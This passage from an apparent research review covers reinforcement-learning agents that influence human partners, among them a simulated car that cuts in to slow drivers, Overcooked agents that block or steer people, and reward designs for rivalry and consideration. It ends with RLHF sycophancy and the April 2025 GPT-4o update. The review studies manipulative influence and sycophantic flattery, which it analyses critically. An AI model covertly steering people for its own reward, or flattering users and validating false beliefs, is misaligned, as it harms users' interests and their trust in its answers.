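where v is the speed of the person's car and C is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The car earned more the more it slowed the person down, while participants earned points for making progress. It chose its moves by planning rather than by RL, and it assumed that drivers always respond in the same way, for example by braking when the car cuts in.

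Forty-five participants chose online from a menu whether to yield or pass, and another 10 drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. In the last encounters, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than in the first, and the drivers made significantly more progress. Better control of the simulator probably doesn't explain the drivers' change, because they had practised alone until they consistently reached expert-level scores.

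Sagheb and colleagues would have concluded that cutting in works if they had stopped after a few encounters. They therefore designed a method that also predicts how a person's responses will change, and with 20 new drivers it kept its influence better than existing methods did. Whether drivers benefit depends on what the car is trying to achieve. The researchers define a robot's policy as influential if it earns the robot more reward than before and makes the person act differently, whether or not the person gains anything.

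### The same score with a different division of work

Sometimes people adapt to an agent but the score doesn't change. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) present software for running browser-based experiments with people and agents, and demonstrate it with Overcooked. They trained an agent in self-play, with a reward of 1 for each delivered dish and small bonuses for putting onions in the pot (0.1) and plating soup (0.3). They then analysed the games of 23 people who each played 20 episodes with it.

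The number of dishes per episode did not change significantly over the 20 episodes, but people delivered a growing share of them. The agent did not learn during the study, so the shift must have started with the people.

A team score can't show this because it adds the two players' deliveries together. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the person delivers two dishes and the agent four in an early episode, and that the person delivers four and the agent two in a later one. The score is six both times. If the developers had kept training the agent on these games, its reward for deliveries would also have been the same in both.

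Pairs of humans improved steadily over their 20 episodes. McDonald and Gonzalez think that people playing with the agent probably kept learning too, but that the flat score hid their progress because the agent could do most of the task alone. Similarly, in a volleyball game they tested, rallies lasted longer between a person and an agent than between two people because the agent reliably returned the ball.

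The extra deliveries don't show that the agent made people work harder. Delivering is only one of the jobs in the kitchen, and people who delivered more dishes may have carried fewer onions. They may have liked delivering, or thought the $0.03 bonus per dish depended on who delivered it. McDonald and Gonzalez describe the study as a proof of concept, not a definitive experiment. To find out who did more work, researchers would need to count every task each player did and measure how long each waited.

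### Learning to steer people from recorded games

An agent can learn to influence people even if its reward covers only the task. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) showed this in Overcooked in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In offline RL, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games without playing any itself. They used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't contain and so discourages the agent from choosing them.

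In one of their tasks, a soup earned double if the person delivered it, so the agent did better by getting the person to deliver. The recordings contained no example of a player successfully doing this. But the agent could combine pieces of different games:

1. In one game, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter.
2. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, drops their current plan and uses the plate to serve soup.
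3. Serving soup earns a reward, so Q-learning assigns a high value to situations in which a plate lies near the partner.
4. Putting a plate there leads to such a situation, so the value of that action rises too.

Suppose a soup is worth 20 points if the agent delivers it and 40 if the person does. If people deliver 20% of soups normally and 60% when there is a plate beside them (both percentages are invented), the average soup is worth 24 points without the plate and 32 with it. An agent trained to maximize points can therefore learn to put a plate beside the person without having any concept of persuasion.

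Hong and colleagues trained the agent on 25 recorded games between people and tested it with 10 new participants. In both kitchens, it earned more reward than either agents that imitated the recordings or an agent trained with a population of self-play partners. In one game, the agent left a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients, and the partner put down an onion to plate the soup.

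In a second experiment, tomato soup was worth double and players could block each other in the kitchens. In the recorded games, one player knew about the bonus and the other knew only that some information was missing. This time the agent also learned to estimate its partner's current strategy from the last few moments of play, by training to predict the partner's next action. It learned to stand between the person and the onions, then return to its own work once the person seemed to be heading for the tomatoes.

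To check that people's behaviour made the difference, the researchers also paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions, whatever the agent did. All the methods then scored about the same, so the new agent's advantage came from changing what its partner did, not from cooking better by itself.

The rise in earnings during a game is weaker evidence. With either kind of agent, teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues interpret as improving coordination. But teams would earn less in the first 100 steps even if nobody adapted, because a game starts with empty pots and nobody can deliver soup until it has cooked.

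The people in these games were presumably happy to score more, but the study measured only reward. A log of the same game could be consistent with either a helpful coach or a colleague who keeps getting in the way. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent may know something useful that the person doesn't, or it may be pursuing the wrong objective.

### Putting influence into the reward

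Some researchers reward influence directly. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2026), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a game in which two players walk towards each other in a corridor. Each is randomly assigned a goal, either to meet the other player or to pass, and doesn't know the other's goal. On every turn, both move forward, either going straight or stepping left or right. If they have the same goal, they need to cooperate. If their goals differ, only one can succeed.

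The agents got 10 points for reaching their goal and −10 for failing, plus a term based on transfer entropy. This measures how much one player's past actions help to predict the other's next action, beyond what the other's own past already reveals. For the agent's next action A, it is

TE = H(A | agent's past) − H(A | agent's past and partner's past)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

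H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Suppose that, based on its own past, the agent is equally likely to step left or right. The entropy of its next step is then 1 bit. If also knowing the partner's recent moves raises the probability of a left step to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits. If the partner's moves don't change the odds, the transfer entropy is 0.

The word "influence" is slightly misleading here, because the agent earns the bonus for letting its partner's moves shape its own. The hope is that people will find an agent easier to understand if it clearly responds to them, and that it will therefore affect what they do.

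Jiang and colleagues trained a responsive agent with a bonus for transfer entropy, a resistant agent with a penalty for it, and an ordinary agent with neither. In simulations, each type trained with an ordinary agent as its partner:

| Type of agent | Success when cooperating | Partner's wins when competing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 48.3% |
| Responsive | 77.0% | 63.4% |
| Resistant | 51.4% | 51.0% |

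The responsive agent was a better teammate, and two responsive agents cooperated successfully 91.7% of the time. It was also easier to beat as an opponent, because it reacted predictably.

The effects on people were much smaller. Twenty-six participants played 100 rounds online with each agent. In cooperative play, their odds of success were 20% lower with the resistant agent than with the responsive one (p = 0.022). Neither agent's results differed significantly from the ordinary agent's, so it is unclear whether the bonus helped people or the penalty hurt them. In competitive play, people tended to win more against the responsive agent, but this could easily be chance.

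Another 21 people walked towards a physical robot that used the responsive or the resistant policy. The difference in cooperation was similar in size but not quite significant (p = 0.057), and competition did not clearly differ. Participants' survey answers did not differ significantly between the agents in either experiment. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people were only moderately aware of the differences. That may be right, but with so few participants the survey could also have missed a real difference in how people felt.

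The same bonus had a worse effect on a simulated highway. Cars with a large bonus drove faster, left shorter gaps and crashed more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a car may speed up behind others to make them change lanes. The bonus also gives a car a reason to get into situations where it has to react to others, for example by driving too close.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, reward influence in the opposite direction, from the agent to its teammates. In their version of Overcooked, an agent gets a bonus if its action makes a teammate more likely to follow up with a useful step soon afterwards:

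bonus = max(P(follow-up | situation, agent's action) − P(follow-up | situation), 0)

An agent earns an influence bonus of 0.2 if passing an onion raises the predicted chance of a follow-up from 0.3 to 0.5. In a kitchen where three agents had to pass ingredients along, agents rewarded simply for handing items over averaged 48 points and sometimes exchanged items back and forth without cooking. Agents trained on the ordinary reward averaged 105, and those with the influence bonus averaged 156.

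Sheng and Paleja used the bonus to create varied practice teams, then trained an agent to play with them and steer the game towards the patterns of the better teams. Ten people each played with the agent as their only teammate, and 20 played with it in pairs. In each group, the agent scored significantly higher than both rival methods in one of three kitchens. However, people who played in pairs trusted their human teammate more than the agent.

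### When the person is the teacher

Agents can also change what people teach them. Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, and an agent whose trainer loses interest has less to learn from, even if its algorithm is excellent.

In *Social Interaction for Efficient Agent Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018), 85 people trained agents to play a game. A leaderboard showing how well other people's agents were doing substantially increased the trainers' engagement and improved their agents. Sending trainers messages about how their agent compared with others led more of them to train for longer and further improved the agents' learning.

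A developer who compared only the final agents might credit the learning algorithm for a gain that came from the trainers' extra effort. That effort isn't necessarily good for the trainers. Someone may keep going because the task has become more fun or because ranking below others upsets them, and training time would look the same in both cases.

Teachers' beliefs about the agent matter too. *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people used rewards mainly to communicate, even when this interfered with the agent's learning. For example, a teacher might direct an agent to a door by giving it 1 point for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away. An agent that paces back and forth can earn half a point every two steps indefinitely, so it may learn never to reach the door. To the teacher, the agent seems not to understand,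 so the teacher may give more of the same feedback.

Hilpert and colleagues studied what people infer from watching an agent learn. They interviewed nine people, then gave a questionnaire to 34 others, who watched videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of training. These 34 people gave 816 answers about the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

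Participants judged the agents' overall progress fairly accurately, but some credited the agents with goals or strategies they didn't have. One person in the interviews thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Another participant thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants, when it was using a table of Q-values. A teacher who believes an agent already cares about safety may see no need to reward safe behaviour. But the participants only watched the agents, so the study can't show whether such beliefs change how people teach.

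### Influence that people would object to

All teamwork involves influence, and much of it is welcome. But it is hard to tell helpful influence, such as an Overcooked agent leaving a plate on a counter for its partner, from pressure the partner would resent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason. This distinction works well for conversation, but an Overcooked agent can't give reasons, so its influence could never count as rational persuasion.

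*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) offers four criteria that fit games better: whether the system has an incentive to change people's behaviour, whether it does so intentionally, whether the influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a system has intent if it can be understood as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective, so it doesn't need a humanlike mind.

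The agent that blocks the onions meets the first criterion because its reward depends on what the person cooks. It arguably also meets the second, because it stops blocking once it predicts that the person has changed plans. It is partly covert, since the person can see the agent blocking the onions but may not know why. Whether it does harm depends on what the person wants. Someone who wants the highest score would probably thank the agent if they learned about the tomato bonus, but someone who was enjoying making onion soup might not.

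The driving study can identify one kind of harmful influence, because the car's reward and the participants' points conflict by design. People lost progress when they yielded, and they stopped yielding when they had the chance to learn. The corridor experiments can also show whether an agent helps or hinders people, since every participant has a known goal. Neither can establish what people would accept, because the researchers assigned the goals.

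Sheng and Paleja came closest to asking whether people welcomed the changes in their own behavior. Their questionnaire covered frustration, satisfaction, whether people often had to adapt their actions to the agent, and whether they had to carry the team. But people may adapt often and not mind, and the published results combine the answers into broad ratings such as trust and work balance. The Overcooked studies by Hong and colleagues and by McDonald and Gonzalez recorded changes in play but did not report whether people welcomed them, and the leaderboard study measured engagement rather than consent.

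A more direct test would be to tell participants after a game what the agent had been doing and why, then let them choose whether to play another game with the same agent or with one that never blocks. McKee and colleagues used a similar choice in the Coins experiments. People who knowingly chose the blocking agent would be treating it as a coach. If most chose the other agent even though it earned them fewer points, the extra points would do little to justify the blocking.

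## Adding a social quantity to the reward

A developer who knows which effects on people are worth having can try to reward them. The usual way is to add a term to the task reward:

R = R_task + w × S

S is a number that stands for a social quantity, such as how much a partner enjoys the game, and w is a weight. Some agents described earlier fit this pattern, including the robot bartender penalized for rudeness and the Coins agents whose social value orientation gave weight to the other player's points.

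To use this formula, a developer has to decide what S should count, how to estimate it during training without asking anybody, and how large to make w. The weight w sets how many task points one social point is worth. Suppose one policy earns 10 task points and 2 social points per game, and another earns 9 and 5. Training favours the second policy if 9 + 5w > 10 + 2w, which means w must be greater than 1/3.

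Research groups have made these choices very differently for an opponent in a card game, the next user of a shared space, and a teammate in a video game.

### A reward for rivalry

Barros and colleagues chose rivalry as the social quantity for agents that play Chef's Hat. Psychologists had linked rivalry to motivation and performance, so a rival might keep people interested in the game. That could also help an agent that learns from its opponents, since it would learn little from people who had stopped trying.

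They calculated a person's rivalry towards an agent as the average of three terms:

rivalry = (similarity + competitiveness + performance) / 3

The similarity term comes from a questionnaire. Before the game, players rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 12 adjectives, and afterwards they rated each opponent on the same 12. The adjectives cover three traits: agency (such as ambitious and decisive), competence (such as intelligent and organised) and communion (such as compassionate and affectionate). With *h* for the person's rating of themselves and *a* for their rating of the agent, the term is

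similarity = √[(agency_h − agency_a)² + (competence_h − competence_a)² + (communion_h − communion_a)²]

Competitiveness is how competitive the person claims to be when playing games. Performance is the person's points minus the agent's, divided by 15.

An agent can't hand out a questionnaire after every move, so it needed its own estimate of each term:

- **Similarity.** A neural network guessed the opponent's traits from their moves. The agent compared the guess with a fixed description of itself, based on how people in a first study had rated that type of agent.
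- **Competitiveness.** The agent used its average confidence in its own moves, which it got by converting Q-values into estimated chances of winning.
- **Performance.** The agent compared points as before, but from its own side.

Barros and colleagues trained the network on 16,000 pairs of moves and board positions from the first study, and it reached 83% accuracy. The accuracy is hard to interpret because the data came from only 28 games. If moves by the same person were in both the training and the test data, the network could do well by recognising individual players. The labels also covered only how decisive, innovative and creative a player was, while the formula also requires a measure of communion.

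The agent's final reward was

R = Ro + 0.2 × Rh

where Ro is the original reward for winning and Rh is the agent's estimate of rivalry. The researchers found the weight of 0.2 in 1,000 simulated games. They looked for the value that maximised an agent's rivalry towards a copy of itself without costing it many points. Its average score barely changed, from 1.3 without the bonus to 1.2 with it.

### Two studies with players

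In the first study, 28 people each played one game on a web page against three agents, which they knew only as Evan, Dylan and Frankie. One was trained with deep Q-learning, one with proximal policy optimisation, and one moved at random. Rivalry scores were higher for both learning agents than for the random one (p < 0.001), but did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.791).

If these two types of agent do play differently, as earlier work on the game suggested, either their opponents didn't notice the difference or the questionnaire didn't detect it.

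The second study had 25 games and used only deep Q-learning agents:

| Agent | Performance | Rivalry score |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry bonus, learning during the game | 1.50 | 0.44 |
| No bonus, learning during the game | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| No bonus, no longer learning | 0.41 | 0.30 |

All the differences between agents in this table were statistically significant, and Barros and colleagues concluded that the rival agent had triggered more rivalry in people. But participants' ratings of how similar the three agents were to themselves did not differ significantly (p = 0.457), nor did their willingness to play with each agent again (p = 0.9). With 25 people, the study could have missed small effects, but these two measures depended most directly on what people thought of the agents.

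People also scored more points on average in the second study than in the first (3.06 against 2.25). Barros and colleagues suggest that the rival may have motivated them, but acknowledge that the two groups of players might simply have differed. The opponents also differed, which may matter more. A match of Chef's Hat gives out a fixed number of points, so people can score more only if their opponents score less. The higher average could therefore equally reflect weaker opponents. The unit is also unclear, since the winner of a match gets only 3 points, which is less than the 3.06 average.

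Barros and colleagues suspect that people couldn't judge an agent's traits from card play alone, and they propose giving future agents a body, gestures or emotional expressions. Gäde and colleagues are preparing a humanoid robot for Chef's Hat, which would make this possible. But people might then react to the robot's appearance, which Barros and colleagues had used a web page to avoid.

### Checking the formula

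The rivalry score is based on a theory from *The Psychology of Rivalry* (Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, 2010), which defines rivalry as a relationship that makes competition matter more to someone than the objective stakes would justify. The theory predicts that competitors become stronger rivals if they are similar, have met often and have been evenly matched in the past. The paper's data on American college basketball teams supported the prediction that similarity and a shared history lead to rivalry.

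The formula for similarity gets this backwards, because it calculates a distance, which is larger when two players are less alike. Take a person whose traits, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.8 for agency, 0.7 for competence and 0.5 for communion, and who rates an agent at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.245. Suppose the person's competitiveness is 0.8 and they beat the agent by 9 points to 6, so that performance is 3/15 = 0.2. Then:

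Different traits: (0.245 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.415

Identical traits: (0 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.333

Under the published equations, the person would feel less rivalry towards an agent exactly like them than towards one with different traits. Using 1 minus the distance would fix this, giving 0.585 for different traits and 0.667 for identical ones. Barros and colleagues evidently intended something like this, since they chose the weight assuming that an agent's rivalry is highest towards its own copy. Their program may have used a corrected version.

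The performance term has a similar problem. If rivals are evenly matched, the term should be highest when the scores are close, but it keeps rising as the person's lead grows. With identical traits and the same competitiveness, a 9–0 win gives a rivalry of 0.467, compared with 0.267 for a draw.

Kilduff and colleagues use "competitiveness" to mean a history of close contests between two particular opponents, and they argue that rivalry depends more on the relationship than on either opponent's character. Barros and colleagues instead used each participant's general competitiveness, which is the same whichever of the three agents the participant faces, so it can't explain why one agent seems more of a rival than another. Their participants also met the agents for only three or four matches, which left little time for a shared history.

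Even with a corrected formula, a higher score would not be enough to show a social effect. Barros and colleagues note that differences in rivalry mirrored differences in performance. The score could have risen because the agent won more points, even if people felt nothing.

It is unclear from the published numbers why the score rose. For it to go from 0.30 to 0.44, the three terms together must increase by 0.42, and competitiveness can't contribute. The performance figures in the table can't be the formula's performance term, because that term stays below 1 in a game to 9 points. If they are average points, the gap between 1.50 and 0.41 is only 0.07 after dividing by 15, and it should lower the rival agent's score. Nearly all the increase would then have to come from the similarity term, where the researchers found no significant difference.

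The rival agent's better play also has a simple explanation. Two of the three terms in its bonus reward it for being ahead and for expecting to win, so the bonus largely repeats the task reward. The third term, similarity, compares the opponent's moves with a fixed description of the agent. The agent's own style of play doesn't affect this term, so the agent can change it only by getting its opponent to play differently.

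A direct question, such as "Did this opponent feel like a rival?", would have been a better test. The questionnaire had a similar question about how competitive each opponent seemed, but the published results don't include the answers.

### Leaving things usable for the next person

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, count something more practical than a feeling: how well other people can pursue their own aims once the agent has finished. At every step except the last, their agent receives

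r = α₁ × r₁

and at the step that ends its task it receives

r = α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, s′ is the state the agent leaves the world in, and γ is the discount factor. Each V is a guess about someone else's interests, so V(s′) is the return that person can expect from then on. P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients", and when α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

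One of their examples involves a garden. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, retell it with names. The agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and each step costs them 1 point. The shortest path crosses Alice's flowers, and she loses 20 points if anybody walks on them. The agent cares about Bob as much as about itself, and the researchers vary how much it cares about Alice:

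| Weight on Alice | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Walks through the flowers |
| 1 | Walks around them |
| 10 | Builds a fence, at a cost of 50 points |

The fence stops Bob from trampling the flowers later, which saves Alice 20 points. With a weight of 1 on Alice's reward, this is worth 20 to the agent, less than it loses by building the fence. With a weight of 10, it is worth 200, so the agent builds the fence. Helping Alice this way also makes Bob worse off, because he now has to take the long way round.

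When several people are affected, the developer has to decide how to combine their interests. In another example, six agents want to play with the same doll, and one of them decides where to leave it. If it maximises the average return, it puts the doll near the majority. If it gives priority to whoever would be worst off, it puts the doll where the longest walk is as short as possible. If it is penalised for harm but gets no credit for help, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make things worse for one of the others. The 2024 paper also suggests giving larger weights to people who would otherwise do worst.

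The reward can also depend on what others are able to do, which is often easier to find out than how much they would value it. In a version with a locked mail room, the agent has to leave the only key in one of three places, and five others with access to different rooms may need it later. The agent's bonus is α₂ times the share of them who can reach the key. With α₂ = 1, it leaves the key in the nearest room, which 40% can enter. With α₂ = 5, it walks further to a room open to 80%, and with α₂ = 25, it goes to the common area, which everyone can reach. Going from 80% to 100% then adds 5 points to the bonus, so the agent will walk up to five extra steps to include the last person.

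This approach can account for needs that the agent doesn't share. In a kitchen example, the agent has handled peanuts and the next cook is allergic to them. An agent that considers only its own possible future tasks there cleans up in one step, which leaves the allergic cook unable to work. The considerate agent takes two steps to disinfect the kitchen.

These experiments used small simulated grids and no human participants. The other agents acted only after the first had finished, and they followed fixed policies, whereas real partners adapt. The researchers also told the agent what the others valued, including how upset Alice would be. They warn that an agent that misjudges people's interests could harm them while trying to help.

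Adding the social term at the end of the task also creates a risk that the agent will put off finishing if it expects the term to be negative. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted, and the task can be finished.

### Rewarding only the agent's help

*Honor of Kings* is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) first asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. Each could choose up to five goals. More players chose a high MVP score, which rates individual performance, than chose winning. The other three of the five most popular goals were taking part in team fights, collecting resources and having "highlights", such as killing two or more opponents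 in a row.

Apart from winning, which the agent already pursued, the researchers turned these goals into a reward. For example, a kill by the human player earned 1 point, a death cost 1 and a highlight earned 2. A program can read all of this from the game, so the agent doesn't need to guess anyone's feelings. The agent then maximised

J = V_task + α × V_human

where V_task is the expected return from the ordinary game reward and V_human is the expected return from the human's goals.

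When trained with the plain weighted sum, the agent followed its human-like teammate around for the whole game in simulated matches, and the team won far less often. Gao and colleagues blame how the reward assigns credit. An agent standing near a player who gets a kill is rewarded even if the player would have got it anyway, so the agent learns to stand nearby.

Their solution was to reward only what the agent adds:

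1. They paired the original agent, which had trained only to win, with a model of a human player. A neural network learned to predict how well the human does on their own goals in each situation.
2. They froze this prediction and used it as a baseline. The gain from an action is

   gain = human's return after the action − baseline

3. A second network learned the average size of the gain in each situation, using only cases where the gain was positive.
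4. The agent's training favoured actions whose gain was above that average, alongside actions that helped the team win.

Suppose the baseline is 10 points. If the human ends up with 10 after the agent stands beside them, the gain is 0. If they end up with 13 after the agent leaves them a valuable monster, the gain is 3. (These numbers are invented, but the trained agent did learn to give up monsters that the original agent competed for.)

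The 30 players then tested both agents, without knowing which was which. Half were in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates:

| Measure | Top 1%: original | Top 1%: human gain | Top 30%: original | Top 30%: human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
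| Participation in fights | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

People did better on all four of their own goals with the new agent and rated it much higher, even though their teams won slightly less often and each win paid an extra $2. A developer who looked only at win rate would have kept the original agent. The lower win rate could be due to chance, since each rate is probably based on about 150 matches, but simulated tests with 10,000 matches per agent also showed a small drop.

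This is much stronger evidence than the rivalry studies provide, because both the game statistics and the players' opinions improved. The ratings still have two weaknesses. The consent form told participants that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. The original agent had never trained to do this, so some of its low ratings may reflect participants' disappointment at not getting the help they were promised. The people who rated the agents had also chosen the goals, and other players might want different things.

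The new agent also had the advantage of practising with a model of a human player, while the original had trained only with other agents. Some of the improvement might therefore come from this practice rather than the new reward. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would need to test an agent with the same extra training but no bonus for human gain.

*CollabBench* (2026) compares language models that help people with simulated household tasks. Fifteen participants worked with an untrained model, a model trained without an "affective reward", and one trained with it. Both trained models needed fewer steps than the untrained one. But participants rated the one with the affective reward much higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the other trained model as efficient but cold. The group was small and mostly male, with an average age of about 22, but comparing two trained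 models makes it easier to attribute the difference in ratings to the affective reward.

The trial in *Honor of Kings* also put only one person in a team with four agents, so the agents didn't face the difficult choice of which person's goals to support. In an ordinary match with several human teammates, an agent would have to choose, because only one of them can take a given monster. The considerate agent has to make a similar choice between Alice and Bob.

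### What each method needs to know about people

| | Barros and colleagues | Alamdari and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social quantity | Rivalry with an opponent | Other people's future returns or options | A teammate's progress towards their own goals |
| What developers need in advance | A theory of rivalry and ratings of players' traits | What others want, and how likely each possibility is | A list of goals and a model of how people play |
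| What the agent uses in training | Opponents' moves, points and its own confidence | The state it leaves behind | The teammate's results compared with a baseline |
| Test with people | 25 games | None | 30 people, 20 matches each |

The considerate agent needs the most knowledge, because to calculate V(s′) it must know how good every possible final state is for everyone who might come next. The version with options reduces this to a list of tasks and what each one requires, which may be realistic for a kitchen or an office.

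Gao and colleagues could ask players what they wanted, and the game already logged most of it. Many other partners want things that aren't logged, such as feeling respected or learning something. The researchers suggest learning such goals from human feedback, but that brings back the problem of estimating them.

Barros and colleagues tried to estimate feelings of rivalry, which a log can't record, from card moves. This required a correct theory of rivalry, a formula that matched it and a reliable guess at people's traits. An error in any of these would train the agent to optimise the wrong quantity, and the agent's return would not reveal the error. Developers could more simply reward behaviour that tends to go with good ratings, such as not discarding playable cards in Hanabi, but they would have to check that it still goes with good ratings once agents are trained to produce it.

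All three methods estimate the social term without feedback from the partner during training, so it is important to ask people afterwards, with questions that don't just repeat the formula. The *Honor of Kings* players rated their experience separately from their MVP scores, so their answers could have contradicted the reward. Training and evaluation used nearly the same formula for the rivalry score, so a mistake in it would affect both.

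### Choosing the weight

The effect of a weight depends on the scale and timing of the term it multiplies. The rivalry reward multiplies Rh by 0.2. If Rh is about 0.4 and the agent receives the bonus once per match, the bonus adds 0.08, compared with 1 for a win. If the agent receives it after each of 12 actions, it adds up to 0.96, almost as much as another win, and gives the agent a reason to make matches last longer. Barros and colleagues describe Rh as the mean of its three terms, but their equation adds them without dividing by three. If their program also left out the division, the bonus would be three times as large.

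Increasing the weight that an agent's reward gives to others doesn't always improve the overall outcome. Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a simulated workshop where two agents each try to make a box, one after the other, and both need the only key to the factory. With a weight of 0, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second can't make its box. With a small weight, the first agent puts the key back, which lowers its own reward slightly and helps the second a lot. With larger weights, it also carries materials for the second agent. The first agent loses more reward from this extra work than the second gains, so their average reward falls.

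Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation. Raising α improved the human model's results on its own goals but reduced wins. When α was too high, the team lost so often that even the MVP score fell. They chose an α of 2, which greatly improved the human's results and reduced wins only slightly.

They also tried replacing the constant trade-off with a rule about when to help. The agent supported its teammate's goals only when it estimated that the team was doing well enough, and otherwise concentrated on winning. Raising this threshold led to more wins and less help. The rule makes sense for a player who enjoys highlights but would be annoyed to lose a close match because of them.

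Alamdari and colleagues point out that people's rewards may be on different scales. If Alice loses 20 points when someone tramples her flowers and Bob loses 5 when he has to walk further, it doesn't follow that Alice minds four times as much. A developer could adjust the weights to compensate, but would first need a way to compare how much each of them cares.

With a single partner, the developer could at least ask that person what they prefer. Gao and colleagues suggest setting the threshold according to players' preferences, but they tested only one version of the new agent with people. If players had tried several weights and chosen one for their remaining matches, the researchers would have learned how many wins each player was willing to give up for a better game of their own. Players in the top 1% might well have chosen differently from those in the top 30%.

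## When people's approval is the reward: chat assistants

Developers of chat assistants have far more human feedback than developers of game agents. They can pay people to compare responses, and millions of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for free. Developers can then use a person's reaction as the reward, which seems to address the complaint that RL leaves out the human partner.

### From comparisons to a reward

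The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already write responses:

1. The model writes two responses to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the one they prefer.
3. After many such choices, a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a number that reflects how likely people are to prefer it.
4. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and RL makes high-scoring responses more likely.

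In the third step, developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If three-quarters of people prefer A, the gap that fits is about 1.10.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what the fourth step does to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. RL raises the expected reward but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

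new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is larger when developers optimise harder. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If three-quarters of raters prefer agreement, RL with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 56%, and β = 2 raises it to 79%. If three-quarters prefer the correction instead, β = 1 lowers agreement to 12.5%. RL therefore exaggerates whichever preference the raters have.

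Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score responses higher when they agree with a user's mistake. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's own, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. As the researchers had a language model write more candidate responses and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others.

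A remedy that follows from the same analysis is to add a negative social term to the reward, a penalty for each response that agrees with a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of 1.10 brings agreement back to 30%. However, a program has to detect agreement during training, and a model may learn to agree in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it.

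### Why approval differs from benefit

Approval reflects the partner's own experience more closely than the rewards that people gave Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, for baking a cake. But someone who asks whether to send an angry email to their boss rates the answer before the boss has replied. An answer that convinces them they are right may also convince them that it was good advice. And their rating can't take into account what they can't see, such as an error that the assistant didn't mention.

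Paid annotators have some of these weaknesses too, but they usually judge answers to other people's questions, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up is rating an answer to their own. Shapira and colleagues suspect that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person is more likely to believe a mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this.

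### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the updated model as overly supportive but disingenuous and attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

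OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

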